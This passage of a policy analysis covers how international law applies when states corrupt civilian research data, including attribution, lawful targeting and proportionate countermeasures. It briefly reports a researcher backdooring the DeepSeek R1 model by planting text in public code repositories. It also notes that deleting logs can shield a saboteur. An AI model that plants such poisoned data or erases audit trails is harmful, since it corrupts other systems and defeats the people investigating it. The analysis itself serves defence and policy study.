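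CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, part of a legal toolkit hosted by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, describes cyber incidents at a state-run hospital. A neighbouring state obtains several months of the hospital's vaccine research, and an attack blocks access to test results for two days. The scenario examines whether these incidents violate sovereignty or the rule against intervention, or amount to a use of force. It covers theft and disruption, but not how the law would apply if an attacker had left the data in place and changed some of the numbers.

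ELAC (2022), an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, reports that binding rules already protect vaccine research, and that some require states to take active steps. But it says states still need to clarify what counts as harm, when a violation requires intent, and which steps are enough. All three questions matter for corrupted data. A false result may hurt nobody for years, and a forger who posts a dataset publicly may have no particular victim in mind. Duties to take active steps could help because they might apply to a government that ignored warnings about forgers on its territory, even if nobody could prove it had hired them.

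*When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) explains that civilian infrastructure can be lawfully attacked during an armed conflict only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A database of hospital trials would not normally be a lawful target, but measurements used to design armour might be. Lawyers disagree about whether data count as an object that this rule protects.

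Governments could agree on a norm before they settle these questions. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what talks on military AI could learn from existing norms for cyberspace. A promise not to corrupt civilian medical or safety data would be a sensible start, since falsifying such data could also harm the country that did it. The promise would be hard to verify, though, because a state that broke it could call the false data an honest mistake.

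### Attribution when the damage looks like error

According to one position quoted in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, only acts attributable to a state can violate the rule against intervention. A government making a legal complaint therefore has to show that someone changed the data deliberately, identify that person, and show that they were acting for a state.

Showing that a change was deliberate is unusually hard in science. In the earlier example of 10,000 studies, each error an investigator found had only a 1 per cent chance of being tampering. Suppose the logs show that someone changed the value from an unfamiliar internet address, which happens in half of tampering cases but only 1 per cent of honest errors. That clue raises the chance of tampering to 34 per cent, and a second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 96 per cent. Deleting the logs can therefore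 protect a saboteur better than improving the forgery would.

Scientists may also destroy the evidence without realising it. When agents flagged a problem in Gyevnár and colleagues' main experiment, they usually attributed it to an honest mistake. A curator who receives such a report will probably correct the file without investigating further. By the time anyone suspects a state, the repository may have deleted its logs and the account's owner may have disappeared.

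Finding the culprit is even harder if there was no break-in. Google could study UNC6508's malware and the accounts the group used, but a false dataset on a public site may leave only an email address and some numbers. The skill involved isn't clear evidence of a state either. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a lone security researcher put a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Motive doesn't prove who was responsible, because a company might benefit from the same false result as its government.

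International law allows an injured state to respond with measures that would normally be unlawful, but they must be proportionate and directed at the state responsible. A government that used them against a wrongly accused country would itself be breaking the law. Corrupting the suspected country's research in return would be an especially poor response, because the false data could spread to other countries and would be difficult to withdraw.

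Much of the practical response can go ahead even if no one knows whether a foreign intelligence service or a faulty instrument corrupted the data. A repository can suspend the dataset, journals can correct papers that relied on it and laboratories can repeat the experiments. Governments could fund that work immediately and reserve public accusations and sanctions for cases with evidence from outside the data, such as payments, intercepted messages or a witness.
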